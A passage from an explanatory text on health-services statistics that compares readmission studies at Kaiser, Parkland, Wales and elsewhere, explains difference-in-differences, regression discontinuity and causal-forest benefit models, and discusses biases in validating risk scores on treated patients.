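In symbols, with *Ȳ* for the readmission rate in each group,

$$\text{effect}=(\bar Y_{\text{high, after}}-\bar Y_{\text{high, before}})-(\bar Y_{\text{low, after}}-\bar Y_{\text{low, before}})$$

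Difference-in-differences, as this method is called, assumes that the two groups' readmission rates would have moved in parallel without the programme, even if the groups differ in other ways. Data can't prove this, because nobody observed what would have happened to high-risk patients after 2016 without the programme, but analysts can check whether the two rates moved together in the years before. A new treatment that mostly helped very sick patients would break the assumption and make the programme look more effective than it was. Neglecting low-risk patients while staff phoned the others would do the same, because it would raise the comparison rate.

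With this method, Marafino and colleagues estimated that the programme reduced readmissions by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1. They also report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93), which means the programme was associated with 9% lower odds of readmission. The odds are the chance that a patient is readmitted divided by the chance that they aren't.

The two figures do not match exactly. For a patient with a 27% risk, an odds ratio of 0.91 means a fall of about 1.8 points. One possible reason for the mismatch is that "parallel" can mean an equal fall in points or an equal percentage fall. In the invented table, the low-risk rate fell by half a point, or about 5%. If the high-risk rate would also have fallen by half a point without the programme, the programme's effect is 2.5 points. If it would have fallen by 5%, to 25.6%, the effect is only 1.6 points.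 A reasonable estimate of the benefit is roughly two points, with more uncertainty than either published interval shows.

The odds ratio for death within 30 days was 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04). Deaths are an important check because a programme can lower readmissions by keeping away patients who need hospital care. If Kaiser's case managers had persuaded many seriously ill people not to return, deaths should have gone up.

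Some high-risk patients before 2016 were getting help too, from the older local programmes, so this comparison measures the gain from replacing those programmes with one standard programme and an automatic rule for entry.

### Regression discontinuity

A patient with a score of 24.9% and another with 25.1% are practically the same, and a slightly different blood result would have swapped their positions. Yet the system assigned only one of them to the programme, so assignment close to the threshold is almost as good as random.

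To use this, analysts plot the readmission rate against the score. Without a programme the rate should climb smoothly. Suppose it is 20.2% among patients with a score of 23 and 21.0% among those with 24, so that the line is heading for 21.8% at a score of 25. If only 19.1% of patients at 25 return, the line has dropped by 2.7 points just where the programme begins. That drop is the estimated effect. Formally, with *S* for the score and *Y* for readmission, it is

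$$\lim_{s\downarrow 25}E[Y\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\uparrow 25}E[Y\mid S=s]$$

or the rate approached from above the threshold minus the rate approached from below. The method is called regression discontinuity, after the break in the fitted line.

Comparing patients just above and below the 25% threshold fails if anyone can manipulate their scores. A doctor who knew how the score worked might record an extra diagnosis to get a worried patient into the programme, and the patients at 25.1% would then differ from those at 24.9%. Kaiser calculates the scores overnight, which leaves little room for this. The method also fails if another service starts at the same score, or if analysts mistake a natural bend in the curve for a break. Using only patients very close to the threshold reduces the second risk, but the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. Shadow scores also help, since a break at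 25% in the years before the programme would suggest another cause. Doctors could also refer patients with lower scores to the programme. If some patients just below the threshold entered this way, the programme's true effect is slightly larger than the break.

Kaiser's break for readmissions was 2.7 points (2.2 to 3.2), close to the first estimate. For deaths it was 0.7 points (just above zero to 1.4). That would mean seven lives saved per 1,000 patients, a remarkably large effect for phone calls and appointments, and an interval that barely excludes zero is weak evidence for it.

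| | Difference-in-differences | Regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Change in readmissions | −2.5 points (−3.1 to −2.0) | −2.7 points (−3.2 to −2.2) |
| Deaths | Odds ratio 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) | −0.7 points (−1.4 to −0.0) |
| Main assumption | High- and low-risk rates would have moved in parallel | Patients just above and below 25% are alike |
| Patients it applies to | Everyone with a score of 25% or more, on average | Medium-risk patients near 25% |

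The estimates are more believable together because they could be wrong for different reasons. The regression discontinuity result gives no direct information about a patient with a 60% risk, and an average over all assigned patients can hide large differences among them. Kaiser later tested the programme in a randomised evaluation, but only among patients below the threshold.

With a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, the programme prevents one readmission for every 40 patients enrolled. Kaiser enrols about 40,000 patients a year, so it would prevent about 1,000 readmissions. The 2020 paper estimated 1,210 (990 to 1,430), using an earlier estimate of the effect. At the invented prices used for the cost threshold, the programme would have to prevent one readmission for every 30 patients to break even, so Kaiser's might not pay for itself, though its real costs may be quite different.

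The estimate also indicates how strong the feedback loop is in practice. If about 27% of high-risk patients would have returned without the programme, it prevented roughly a tenth of their readmissions, about the same share as Michigan's phone calls may have prevented. Even a programme with unusually good evidence would therefore only slightly change its score's measured accuracy.

### Parkland and Wales

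Parkland Hospital in Dallas got a larger reduction with fewer patients. *Allocating Scarce Resources in Real Time to Reduce Heart Failure Readmissions* (Amarasingham, Patel and colleagues, 2013) describes software that ranked heart failure patients by risk every day, using the first 24 hours of each patient's record. Staff gave the highest-risk quarter intensive help, largely with resources the hospital already had. According to a summary in I.M. Matters (2013), a newsletter for physicians, the researchers counted readmissions to any hospital, which avoids the gap in Duke's figures.

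In the year before the change, 26.2% of 834 heart failure admissions led to a readmission, compared with 21.2% of 913 in the year after. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93). Over the same period, readmission rates did not change significantly among patients with pneumonia or heart attacks, who were outside the programme.

Pneumonia and heart attack serve as controls, as low-risk patients did at Kaiser, and make the study much stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison. But their readmission rates could have fallen by a point or two and still shown "no significant change", and subtracting such a fall would shrink the effect.

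The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. Amarasingham and colleagues report 45 fewer readmissions and a "number needed to treat" of 20, which they get by dividing all 913 patients by 45, although only 228 of them received the intensive help. If the programme caused the whole fall, it prevented one readmission for every five patients treated. Even if half of those patients would otherwise have come back, the programme would have had to prevent two in five of their readmissions. Something else probably contributed, such as a general improvement in Parkland's heart failure care.

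The Welsh trial of PRISM, known as PRISMATIC, had the opposite result, with emergency admissions about 1% higher once practices had the score. It used a stepped wedge design, which suits a tool that everyone will eventually get. The 32 practices formed 11 clusters, which all started without PRISM and received it in random order. In any month, the researchers could compare practices that had the score with practices still waiting for it.

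Snooks and colleagues estimate that other care increased as well, with emergency department visits up by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. Health service costs rose by £76 per patient per year (£46 to £106), though the software, training and staff time cost only 11p per patient in the first year. They found no difference in deaths. In questionnaires, patients reported slightly better physical health and slightly less satisfaction with their care.

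PRISM seems unlikely to have caused all of this. Fifty-eight staff registered to use it, and they logged in 260 times, about eight times per practice. Most practices printed a list, mainly for the scheme that paid them to review high-risk patients. Yet the estimated cost also rose by £61 a year among the 80% of patients at lowest risk, whom practices would rarely have reviewed. In a stepped wedge trial, the months with the new tool come later on average than the months without it, so the result depends on how well the analysis removes background trends. The difference in cost before adjustment was £13. The trial is good evidence that giving practices a score did not reduce admissions, but weaker evidence that the score increased them.

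### Why the results differ

The table compares the programmes for discharged patients. The intervals for Parkland, AIRTIGHT and the Michigan phone calls are calculated from the published counts.

| Programme | Comparison | Change in readmissions, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkland | Year before | −5.0 | −9.0 to −1.0 |
| Kaiser, Northern California | Difference-in-differences | −2.5 | −3.1 to −2.0 |
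| Michigan phone calls | Randomised | −2.0 | −5.9 to +2.0 |
| AIRTIGHT | Randomised | −1.1 | −4.4 to +2.2 |
| Camden, over 180 days | Randomised | +0.8 | −6.0 to +7.6 |

The two non-randomised studies found clear reductions, but the randomised trials did not. The non-randomised studies could be biased, but the trials were also too small to be conclusive. A true reduction of 2.5 points lies within every interval in the table. At AIRTIGHT's readmission rate, a trial would need about 6,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size, and AIRTIGHT had 1,876. Kaiser's interval is narrow because the study was very large. However, even with more patients, the interval would account only for chance, not for the possibility that high- and low-risk rates were diverging for some other reason.

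Delivery must also explain some of the difference. AIRTIGHT's planners expected 10% of referred patients not to take part, but 75% did not. Staff failed to reach about a third of them before they left hospital, because the patients were having a scan, felt too ill to talk or had already gone home. Others preferred to see their own doctor or did not want to travel. Kaiser's case managers called members of Kaiser's own health plan and could book them in with the plan's doctors. A hospital that discharges patients to dozens of independent practices will find this harder.

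Integration alone doesn't guarantee fewer readmissions, though. *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure* (Baecker, Meyers and colleagues, 2020) studied 26,128 patients at Kaiser's sister organisation in Southern California, which has a similar structure, and found that its heart failure programme was not associated with fewer readmissions. Neither a home visit within two days nor a case manager's call within seven days made a visible difference. Patients who had a clinic visit within seven days had a slightly lower risk of readmission, but this may be because patients already back in hospital can't attend, a problem that other follow-up studies share.

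Patients at the very top of the risk range may be hard to help with calls and visits. Camden's patients were in this group. So were the 840 people enrolled in a randomised trial in Singapore, *Transitional care for the highest risk patients*, who had at least two unplanned readmissions in the previous 90 days and a LACE score of 10 or more. The programme had a team follow patients after discharge and see them early in clinic. Patients liked it, but readmissions did not fall significantly. The researchers concluded that help which starts only after discharge has at most a small effect on people this ill.

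Patients in AIRTIGHT's comparison group often received home health services and follow-up calls as part of usual care, so the trial measured what a fuller programme added to moderately good care. A hospital that currently offers no such support might gain more.

### What the score itself contributes

Whether a programme works is a separate question from whether the score that chose its patients is accurate. AIRTIGHT used the score to choose the patients in both groups, so it could test only the programme. The same is true of Kaiser's regression discontinuity, which compares patients in the programme with patients just outside it.

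To find out what the score adds, a hospital has to compare it with another way of filling the same number of places. The programme prevents *n* × *r* × *e* readmissions, where *n* is the number of places, *r* is the average untreated risk of the patients who fill them, and *e* is the share of their readmissions that the programme prevents. In the worked example, *n* is 2,000 and *e* is one third.

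| How the hospital fills 2,000 places | Average untreated risk | Readmissions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14% | 93 |
| Doctors' judgement (assumed) | 25% | 167 |
| The score | 30% | 200 |

Choosing patients by score would prevent 107 more readmissions a year than choosing them by lottery, and 33 more than letting reasonably perceptive doctors choose, but only if the programme works. Parkland's result and Kaiser's difference-in-differences estimate both combine the effect of the help with the effect of choosing patients in a new way, and neither study can separate the two.

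A direct test would randomly assign wards to fill their programme places by score or by judgement, then count readmissions among all discharged patients. In the example, the rates would be 12.0% and 12.3%. Detecting that difference would take about 300,000 patients, and more after allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. Few hospital systems are large enough to run such a trial. PRISMATIC came closest, since it compared practices with and without a score, but it gave the practices no defined programme to use with the score. The community teams meant to support them never became available.

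The accuracy of a score is a separate question from whether the programme works. PRISM had an AUROC of 0.749 before practices began to use it, which is good for a score of its kind, although it underestimated the risk of the patients it scored highest. That accuracy did not reduce admissions. Kaiser's success does not show that its score is accurate either, because regression discontinuity needs only a number and a cut-off, and could have measured the programme's effect just as well with a score that ranked patients badly.

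## Offering help by expected benefit instead of risk

A hospital with 2,000 places in its programme prevents the most readmissions if it gives them to the patients whose risk the programme would lower the most. Those may not be the patients with the highest risk. Expected benefit, as defined earlier, is untreated risk minus risk if treated:

$$b(X)=P(Y(0)=1\mid X)-P(Y(1)=1\mid X)$$

Many papers subtract the other way round, so that a helpful programme has a negative effect. Here a positive number means fewer readmissions.

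### Why the patients at highest risk may gain less

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients of each of these kinds and can enrol only 1,000 in total. The number needed to treat is how many patients the hospital must enrol to prevent one readmission.

| Patients | Untreated risk | Risk if treated | Expected benefit | Share of readmissions prevented | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
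| Advanced heart failure, many recent admissions | 50% | 48% | 2 points | 4% | 50 |
| Several illnesses, medicines just changed | 25% | 19% | 6 points | 24% | 17 |
| Recovering from routine surgery | 6% | 5% | 1 point | 17% | 100 |

Filling the places by risk prevents 20 readmissions, and filling them by benefit prevents 60. A lottery would prevent about 30, so it would do better than the risk score, even though the score ranks these patients perfectly by risk.

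Expected benefit is the untreated risk multiplied by *e*, the share of readmissions that the programme prevents. The earlier cost threshold assumed that *e* is the same for everyone, in which case risk and benefit rank patients in the same order. The order reverses only if *e* falls faster than risk rises. A patient at 50% has twice the risk of a patient at 25%, so the lower-risk patient gains more only if the programme is less than half as effective for the higher-risk one. The cost rule is simpler if a hospital knows the benefit. The programme pays for itself when the benefit is more than *C*/*R*, or 3.3 points at the invented prices of $500 and $15,000. Only the middle group meets this threshold, while the old threshold of 16.7% risk would also have included the heart failure patients.

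Whether risk is a good guide to benefit depends on the treatment. Marafino and colleagues give liver transplants as a case where it is, because the patients most likely to die within three months also gain the most years from a new liver. In other cases, risk has been a poor guide. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which a model's predictions of how long people would stay unemployed were largely unrelated to how much a support programme helped them. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) describes a field experiment with more than 53,000 American college students that tested reminders to renew their financial aid. Reminders worked best on students with a middling chance of renewing on time, and targeting those least likely to do so was counterproductive. Reminding a well-chosen half of the students achieved about 75% of the gain from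 reminding everyone.

The British doctor Geraint Lewis wrote about this idea in 2010, using the term "impactibility models". DuBard and Jackson (2018) describe an early one in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*. Their organisation, Community Care of North Carolina, used data on untreated patients to predict what each treated patient would have cost without help. It then compared that figure with the actual cost and trained a model to predict the difference.

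### Two ways to estimate benefit

The simplest method is the T-learner, where T stands for "two". An analyst trains one model on patients who did not get the programme, to estimate risk without it, and another on patients who did, to estimate risk with it. For each new patient, the analyst runs both models and subtracts the second estimate from the first. If the woman with heart failure has an estimated risk of 14% without the programme and 12% with it, her expected benefit is two percentage points.

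Subtracting one risk from the other makes the errors more serious. If each of her two risks is accurate to within two points, and the errors are independent, the difference is accurate only to within about 2.8 points, which is more than the benefit itself. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) shows a further problem when one group is small. In its example, only ten people have had the treatment, so the treated model has to be a straight line, while the untreated model has enough data to fit a detailed curve. The T-learner then estimates a benefit that varies from person to person, although the true benefit is the same for everyone.

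A causal forest directly estimates how benefit differs between patients. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) describes the method. In the version that is easiest to follow, the computer draws a random sample of patients and divides it in two. It uses one half to build a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as "over 75?" or "admitted in the past month?", and at each step picks the question that best separates patients who seem to gain a lot from those who seem to gain little. It then uses these questions to sort the other half into final groups, called leaves. If 13 of the 50 untreated patients in a leaf were readmitted (26%), and 8 of the 40 treated ones (20%), the estimated benefit for that leaf is six percentage points. One tree is very unreliable, so the computer builds thousands from different samples and averages their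 estimates.

Using different patients to build the tree and to measure the benefit is called honesty. Without it, a chance cluster of readmissions among untreated patients could lead to a question that separates out similar patients, and the same readmissions would then count as evidence that the programme works for them.

As with untreated risk, both methods need comparable treated and untreated patients of every kind. They also need a sensible definition of "treated", because patients who return early miss any later help and can be wrongly counted as untreated, a problem that weakened many of the follow-up studies. Xia, Chang and colleagues (2023) quantify the resulting error in *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) heterogeneous survivors bias-corrected treatment effects*. In their Medicare data, about 17% of patients returned within 30 days and 7% within the first week. Suppose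 a useless service always takes place on day seven. Among the patients still at home to receive it, the readmission rate is (0.17 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07), or 11%, so the service seems to prevent six readmissions per 100 patients. For a sicker group, with 30% returning in a month and 15% in a week, the apparent benefit is 12 points, so a benefit model trained this way would rank the sicker group first for the useless service. Counting everyone the hospital assigned to the service at discharge as treated avoids this error.

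Benefit models are also hard to check. A hospital can compare a patient's predicted risk with what happened, but it can't observe how much the help changed that patient's outcome. Analysts can only compare treated and untreated groups with similar predictions, which takes a lot of data. With the figures in the first table, a trial would need about 1,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the middle group's six-point benefit. Showing that this benefit is larger than the heart failure group's two-point benefit would take about 16,500 patients.

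In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) tested 17 methods, including causal forests and several T-learners, on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. In the data used to build the models, patients predicted to benefit from aspirin did benefit. That pattern disappeared in the data held back for testing, and none of the 17 methods proved reliable. Aspirin may help most stroke patients about equally, which would leave little for any method to find, but a hospital can't know in advance that the benefits of its own programme vary more between patients.

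*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reaches a similar view from a wider set of examples. Choosing people by risk usually worked better than choosing them at random, and real datasets were often too small to show who would benefit most. When the researchers simulated more accurate estimates of benefit, choosing by benefit worked better than choosing by risk, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping people at high risk.

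Some people do have such a preference, perhaps because they feel that the sickest patients have the strongest claim on a nurse's time, even if a call is unlikely to keep them out of hospital. Patients with a low expected benefit may also still need help. The heart failure patients in the table might gain more from a specialist clinic or palliative care than from the standard programme.

### Kaiser's forecast

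Kaiser Permanente had unusually good data for a benefit model, because its records covered the years before and after the Transitions Program launched. In *Predicting preventable hospital readmissions with causal machine learning*, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) used these records to train a causal forest of 8,000 trees.

The predicted benefit was largest for patients with a risk of about 15% to 35% and shrank towards zero at higher risks. It also varied among patients with the same risk. For typical heart failure patients aged 50 or 80, the predicted effect ranged from a six-point fall in the chance of readmission to a 2.5-point rise. The predicted rises were mostly among patients who were very ill when they left hospital. The researchers suggest that some of these readmissions were necessary, and that the programme may have encouraged them by telling patients which symptoms they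 should return for.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if Kaiser chose patients by predicted benefit. They took the patients with the largest predicted benefit within each five-point band of risk, to avoid relying too heavily on one part of the risk range.

| Who gets the programme | Patients a year | Readmissions prevented a year | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 25% or more | 39,985 | 1,246 (1,110 to 1,381) | 33 |
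| Top 10% by benefit in each band | 18,993 | 1,461 (1,294 to 1,628) | 13 |
| Top 20% by benefit in each band | 39,648 | 2,478 (2,262 to 2,694) | 16 |
| Top 50% by benefit in each band | 102,534 | 4,458 (3,925 to 4,990) | 23 |

The abstract reports that choosing patients by expected benefit could prevent as many as 4,458 readmissions a year and lower the number needed to treat from 33 to 23. That is nearly four times as many as the existing programme prevents, but it requires two and a half times as many patients. With about the same number of patients as now, the programme would prevent twice as many readmissions. Expanding from the top 20% to the top 50% would add 62,886 patients and prevent 1,980 more readmissions, or one for every 32 added patients, which is about the same rate as the existing programme.

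Even the twofold gain is uncertain. Kaiser had not assigned anyone below 25% risk to the programme, so the forest had to estimate their benefit from higher-risk patients who resembled them in some ways. A man with a 22% risk might have the same age and diagnosis as one with a 27% risk. The estimates for low-risk patients are still extrapolations, because patients' characteristics together determine almost exactly who crosses the threshold. Marafino and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that no single characteristic does. For patients who had been in the programme, the forest estimated 1,246 readmissions prevented, close to the 1,210 from a separate analysis. That is reassuring only about high-risk patients, and most of the promised gain was to come from lower-risk patients.

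The forecast also tends to be too high because it adds up predicted benefits for patients who were chosen for their large predictions, and some of those predictions are large by chance.

### A randomised trial below the threshold

Kaiser then tested the idea. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, September 2025) describes the first large randomised evaluation of a programme that used a benefit model to choose its patients.

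The team built a new benefit score with a T-learner, using logistic regression and the same inputs as Kaiser's risk score. The training data came from roughly 300 days on either side of the programme's launch at each hospital. Because the programme routinely took only high-risk patients during that period, this model also had to extrapolate to lower-risk patients.

Between May and December 2022, patients at 19 hospitals qualified for the programme if their readmission risk was below 25% and their predicted benefit was above a cut-off set to match local staff time. Their median risk was about 13%. The record system randomly assigned them to the programme or to usual care. The main analysis covered 9,959 of them and counted unplanned readmissions under the rules of HEDIS, a set of quality measures for American health plans. Those rules exclude people with very frequent admissions.

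| | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,902 | 5,057 |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 378 (7.7%) | 415 (8.2%) |
| Died within 30 days | 1 | 3 |

The risk ratio, the readmission rate in the programme group divided by the rate in usual care, was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.07. The best estimate is a 6% reduction, or half a percentage point, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 0.6. At half a point, staff would need to enrol about 200 patients to prevent one readmission. At the invented prices, the programme would spend $100,000 to avoid a $15,000 stay.

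Many patients assigned to the programme did not take part. Some declined, and case managers closed other referrals, usually because the patient already had similar help, such as home health care, or needed something more specialised, such as treatment for alcohol problems. Only four patients in usual care were referred to the programme. To see whether low take-up had hidden a larger effect, the researchers modelled who was likely to drop out and removed those patients from both groups. Readmission rates among the remaining 7,281 were 7.3% and 7.7%, a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.81 to 1.11). If the programme had greatly helped those who took part, removing likely dropouts should have widened the gap.

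The researchers blame the trial's limited statistical power largely on patients not taking part, but the low readmission rate must have mattered at least as much. The researchers had planned to enroll about 9,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in readmissions. When only 8.2% of patients return under usual care, a simple comparison needs about 33,500 patients for the same chance.

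Although the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, its results count against the 2020 forecast. The forecast's number needed to treat of 23 means a benefit of about 4.3 points per patient assigned, well outside the trial's interval. This comparison is rough because the forecast also included high-risk patients and used a different model and a broader definition of readmission. Kaiser's 2021 evaluation, a more informative comparison, found a reduction of 2.5 points (2.0 to 3.1) among high-risk patients. The largest reduction in the trial's interval, 1.6 points, is below the smallest in Kaiser's, even though the trial's patients were supposed to be the low-risk patients who would gain the most.

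The two effects are similar as a share of readmissions, at about a tenth for high-risk patients and 6% in the trial. One would expect this if the programme prevents roughly the same share at every level of risk, in which case a hospital should rank patients by risk after all. The evidence for a constant share is weak, because the 2021 study was not randomised and the trial's estimate is imprecise, but it is at least as good as the evidence that lower-risk patients gain more.

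A benefit score in Wisconsin had similar trouble with lower-risk patients. The health system UW Health built the score using data from an older programme of nurses and social workers, then used it to help choose patients for a new one. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared participants in the new programme with similar non-participants. Among high-risk patients with high benefit scores, the programme was associated with 65 fewer unplanned hospital events a year per 100 patients (1 to 128). Among moderate-risk patients with high benefit scores, it was associated with 72 more, though the interval just reached zero. The score was based on mostly high-risk patients and seems not to have worked for others.

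### What the comparison looked like without randomisation

The Kaiser paper also shows what an analyst would have concluded without a trial. Between March 2019 and April 2022, 46,058 patients who would have qualified under the same rules left hospital. Staff referred 4,113 of them to the programme, and case managers chose patients by hand from May 2021 onward.

| Comparison | Risk ratio for readmission or death | 95% interval |
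|---|---|---|
| Referred or not, before the trial | 1.26 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| The same, after adjustment | 1.15 | 1.04 to 1.27 |
| Randomised | 0.94 | 0.82 to 1.07 |

Before the trial, 12.5% of patients referred to the programme returned to hospital or died, compared with 9.9% of those not referred, so the programme seemed to raise the risk by about a quarter. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnoses, hospital, earlier contact with the programme and both of Kaiser's scores, there was still an apparent increase of 15%, with an interval that excluded zero. The apparent increase disappeared in the trial, where patients were assigned at random.

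This is confounding by indication. The case managers evidently noticed something worrying about the patients they referred that the records did not fully capture. If the randomised figure is right, this confounding made the programme look about a third worse than it was in the unadjusted comparison, and about a fifth worse in the adjusted one. These figures are approximate because the years differ and include the pandemic.

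The error would do even more damage in a benefit model. A T-learner trained on the hand-picked referrals would predict a higher risk for treated patients than for untreated ones, making the programme appear to harm the people case managers most wanted to help. Kaiser used records from the original launch, when a fixed rule assigned patients, which was a sensible way to avoid this.

### The fall in the observed-to-expected ratio

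Marafino and colleagues put more weight on the ratio of observed to expected readmissions. It was 0.97 (0.94 to 1.00) before the trial, 0.79 (0.74 to 0.85) during it and 0.81 (0.76 to 0.87) in the six months afterwards, when all eligible patients entered the programme. They interpret this drop as a sign that choosing patients by benefit may have had a lasting effect.

The programme's effect is far too small to explain the fall in the ratio. About half the trial's patients were assigned to the programme, so if it prevented 6% of their readmissions, the ratio for all patients would fall by 3%, from 0.97 to 0.94. Even an 18% reduction, the largest in the trial's interval, would lower the ratio only to about 0.88. To produce the whole fall, the programme would have had to prevent nearly 40% of readmissions among the patients assigned to it, and the randomised comparison rules that out.

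Because the two groups started with almost identical predicted risks, their separate ratios can be estimated from the average of 0.79 and the risk ratio of 0.94. They come to about 0.77 for the programme group and 0.81 for the usual-care group. The ratio therefore fell by about 0.16 among patients who were not offered the programme, nearly as much as the overall drop of 0.18. The trend after the trial is consistent with this. The ratio should have dropped a little further once everyone was eligible for the programme, but it rose slightly.

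Something else must have changed between the two periods. The earlier one included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed who went into hospital and how readily they returned. The patients may also have been selected differently. During the trial, staff moved many otherwise eligible patients into other specialised programmes before randomisation, while for the earlier years the researchers had to reconstruct eligibility from records. If the patients removed in 2022 were worse off than their scores suggested, the ratio among those who remained would fall without any improvement in care. Other services for discharged patients may also have improved. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations, but a hospital without a randomised group could easily have attributed the entire fall to its new score.

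### Comparing the two ways of choosing patients

Kaiser's trial does not show whether benefit is a better basis than risk for choosing patients, because it used the same benefit score to choose everyone. It also left out low-risk patients with a low predicted benefit, whose results could have shown whether the score separates patients who gain from those who don't. In 2020 the Kaiser team had suggested a trial comparing three ways of choosing patients: by the existing 25% risk threshold, by predicted benefit, and by a lower risk threshold that would add patients between 10% and 25%. That design would show whether benefit is the better basis, but Kaiser ran a simpler trial.

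Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*. They studied 9,266 Medicaid patients at clinics in Washington State, where the company Waymark provides community health workers, pharmacists and therapists. The study measured emergency department visits and hospital admissions of any kind, rather than readmissions specifically.

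From May to August 2024, all the clinics contacted patients in order of risk. In September, one set of clinics switched to ranking them by expected benefit, estimated with a causal forest, while the rest kept ranking by risk. Both sets worked only with the 30% of patients at highest risk, so the study compares two ways of ordering high-risk patients. Staff received a ranked list every month and did not know which method had produced it.

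The two methods gave very different lists, with only a fifth of patients in the top third of both. Ranking by risk favoured people with several chronic illnesses and many past hospital visits, while ranking by benefit favoured those with newer or milder disease who had stopped taking their medicines, had an insurer refuse a prescription or had recently lost reliable access to food. A pharmacist or community health worker can often help with these problems.

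Before the switch, both groups had about 188 visits per 1,000 patients per month. Afterwards, the benefit group had 92.4 fewer than expected (72 to 113 fewer), a reduction of about half. The 2,845 patients who had at least one completed contact with the care team had 208.4 fewer visits than the 356.7 expected.

This is a surprisingly large effect from changing the order of a list. It is larger than the reduction in any of the discharge programmes described earlier, even though those studies compared help with no extra help. The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. Only 31% of patients had any contact with the team, and 31% of 208.4 is 64. The other 28 visits per 1,000 would have to come from patients the team never reached, whose visits would have fallen by about a third for no obvious reason.

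Some other improvement at the clinics that switched could explain the result. Waymark and the health system chose those clinics partly because they were ready for the change and had enough data, and each period lasted only four months. A difference-in-differences comparison can't remove the effect of a new manager or a better appointment system that arrives in the same month as the switch. The researchers found no similar change among lower-risk patients at the same clinics, which makes a general improvement less likely but doesn't rule out one aimed at high-risk patients. All but one of the researchers work for Waymark and have stock options in it. The study justifies a randomised comparison, but its estimate is too large to use for planning.

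### Whether a benefit score escapes the feedback loop

Scoring patients by expected benefit avoids one part of the feedback loop. A T-learner fits separate models to treated and untreated patients, so when the programme keeps treated patients at home, their low readmission rate raises the programme's estimated benefit for similar patients instead of making them look safe. This works only if the hospital has correctly recorded who was treated.

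The feedback loop reappears in the model that estimates risk without the programme. Suppose the hospital in the first table enrols every patient whose medicines have just changed. It sees that 19% of them return, but it has no new untreated patients of that kind, so its estimate of 25% without the programme comes entirely from old records. If the hospital then introduces a better discharge checklist for everybody, the untreated risk might fall to 20% while the treated risk stays at 19%. The true benefit would be one percentage point, but the hospital would still estimate six and keep giving these patients places that others could use.

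If the model instead wrongly gives the surgical patients a low benefit, the error can last just as long, because none of them will enter the programme and there will be no treated outcomes to correct it. A risk score needs data on new untreated patients to stay accurate, and a benefit score also needs data on treated patients who would normally be left out. The hospital therefore has to randomly leave out some high-benefit patients and enrol some low-benefit ones.

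Kaiser stopped randomising in December 2022 and began enrolling every eligible patient, which ended its supply of new untreated patients for comparison. It could have kept randomising on a smaller scale. If the half-point benefit is right, leaving out one eligible patient in ten at random would lead to only about one extra readmission for every 2,000 eligible patients.

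## Measuring the score's accuracy when patients are being treated

Suppose a hospital has used its score for a year and asks an auditor whether the score still estimates untreated risk correctly. The year's records show that some flagged patients got the programme and others did not. The two simplest ways of using those records both give the wrong answer.

### Two simple errors

Suppose that half of the 2,000 flagged patients in the 10,000-patient example live alone and half live with others, and that their risks of readmission without treatment are 45% and 15%. The score doesn't use living arrangements, so it gives them all 30%, which is right on average. Nurses put 1,200 of them in the programme, mostly those who live alone. The programme cuts each enrolled patient's risk by a third.

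| Flagged patients | Live alone | Live with others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the programme | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Return despite the programme | 240 (30%) | 40 (10%) | 280 (23.3%) |
| Not in the programme | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Return without the programme | 90 (45%) | 90 (15%) | 180 (22.5%) |

An auditor who counts all 2,000 flagged patients finds that 460 return, but this figure has outcome bias because the programme changed some of the outcomes. Dropping the treated patients leaves 800, of whom 180 return. This introduces selection bias, because the patients the nurses left out of the programme were mostly at lower risk.

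| Patients counted | Positive predictive value | AUROC of the flag | Observed-to-expected ratio, flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23% | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Untreated patients only | 22.5% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Correct answer for untreated risk | 30% | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The two wrong predictive values nearly agree, so an auditor who tried both methods might think that each confirmed the other. The programme prevented 140 readmissions, but the auditor might also conclude that it does nothing, since treated and untreated patients return at about the same rate.

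Random selection removes only part of the second error. Suppose the hospital treats all the flagged patients except 200 chosen by lottery. About 60 of those 200 return, which gives the correct predictive value of 30%. But flagged patients make up only about 2% of the untreated patients, compared with 20% of all patients, and the flag's AUROC measured among the untreated patients is 0.53.

In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017), Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues measured both errors in simulated groups of 1,000 patients. Half of each group got a treatment that halved the odds of a bad outcome. When sicker patients were moderately more likely to get it, a model with a true AUROC of 0.67 had a measured AUROC of 0.63 on all patients and 0.65 on the untreated. When treatment was assigned at random, the AUROC on all patients was 0.66, but the observed-to-expected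 ratio was 0.79 instead of 1. An auditor using trial data could therefore find a nearly correct AUROC and still wrongly conclude that the model overstates risk.

### Weighted measures of accuracy

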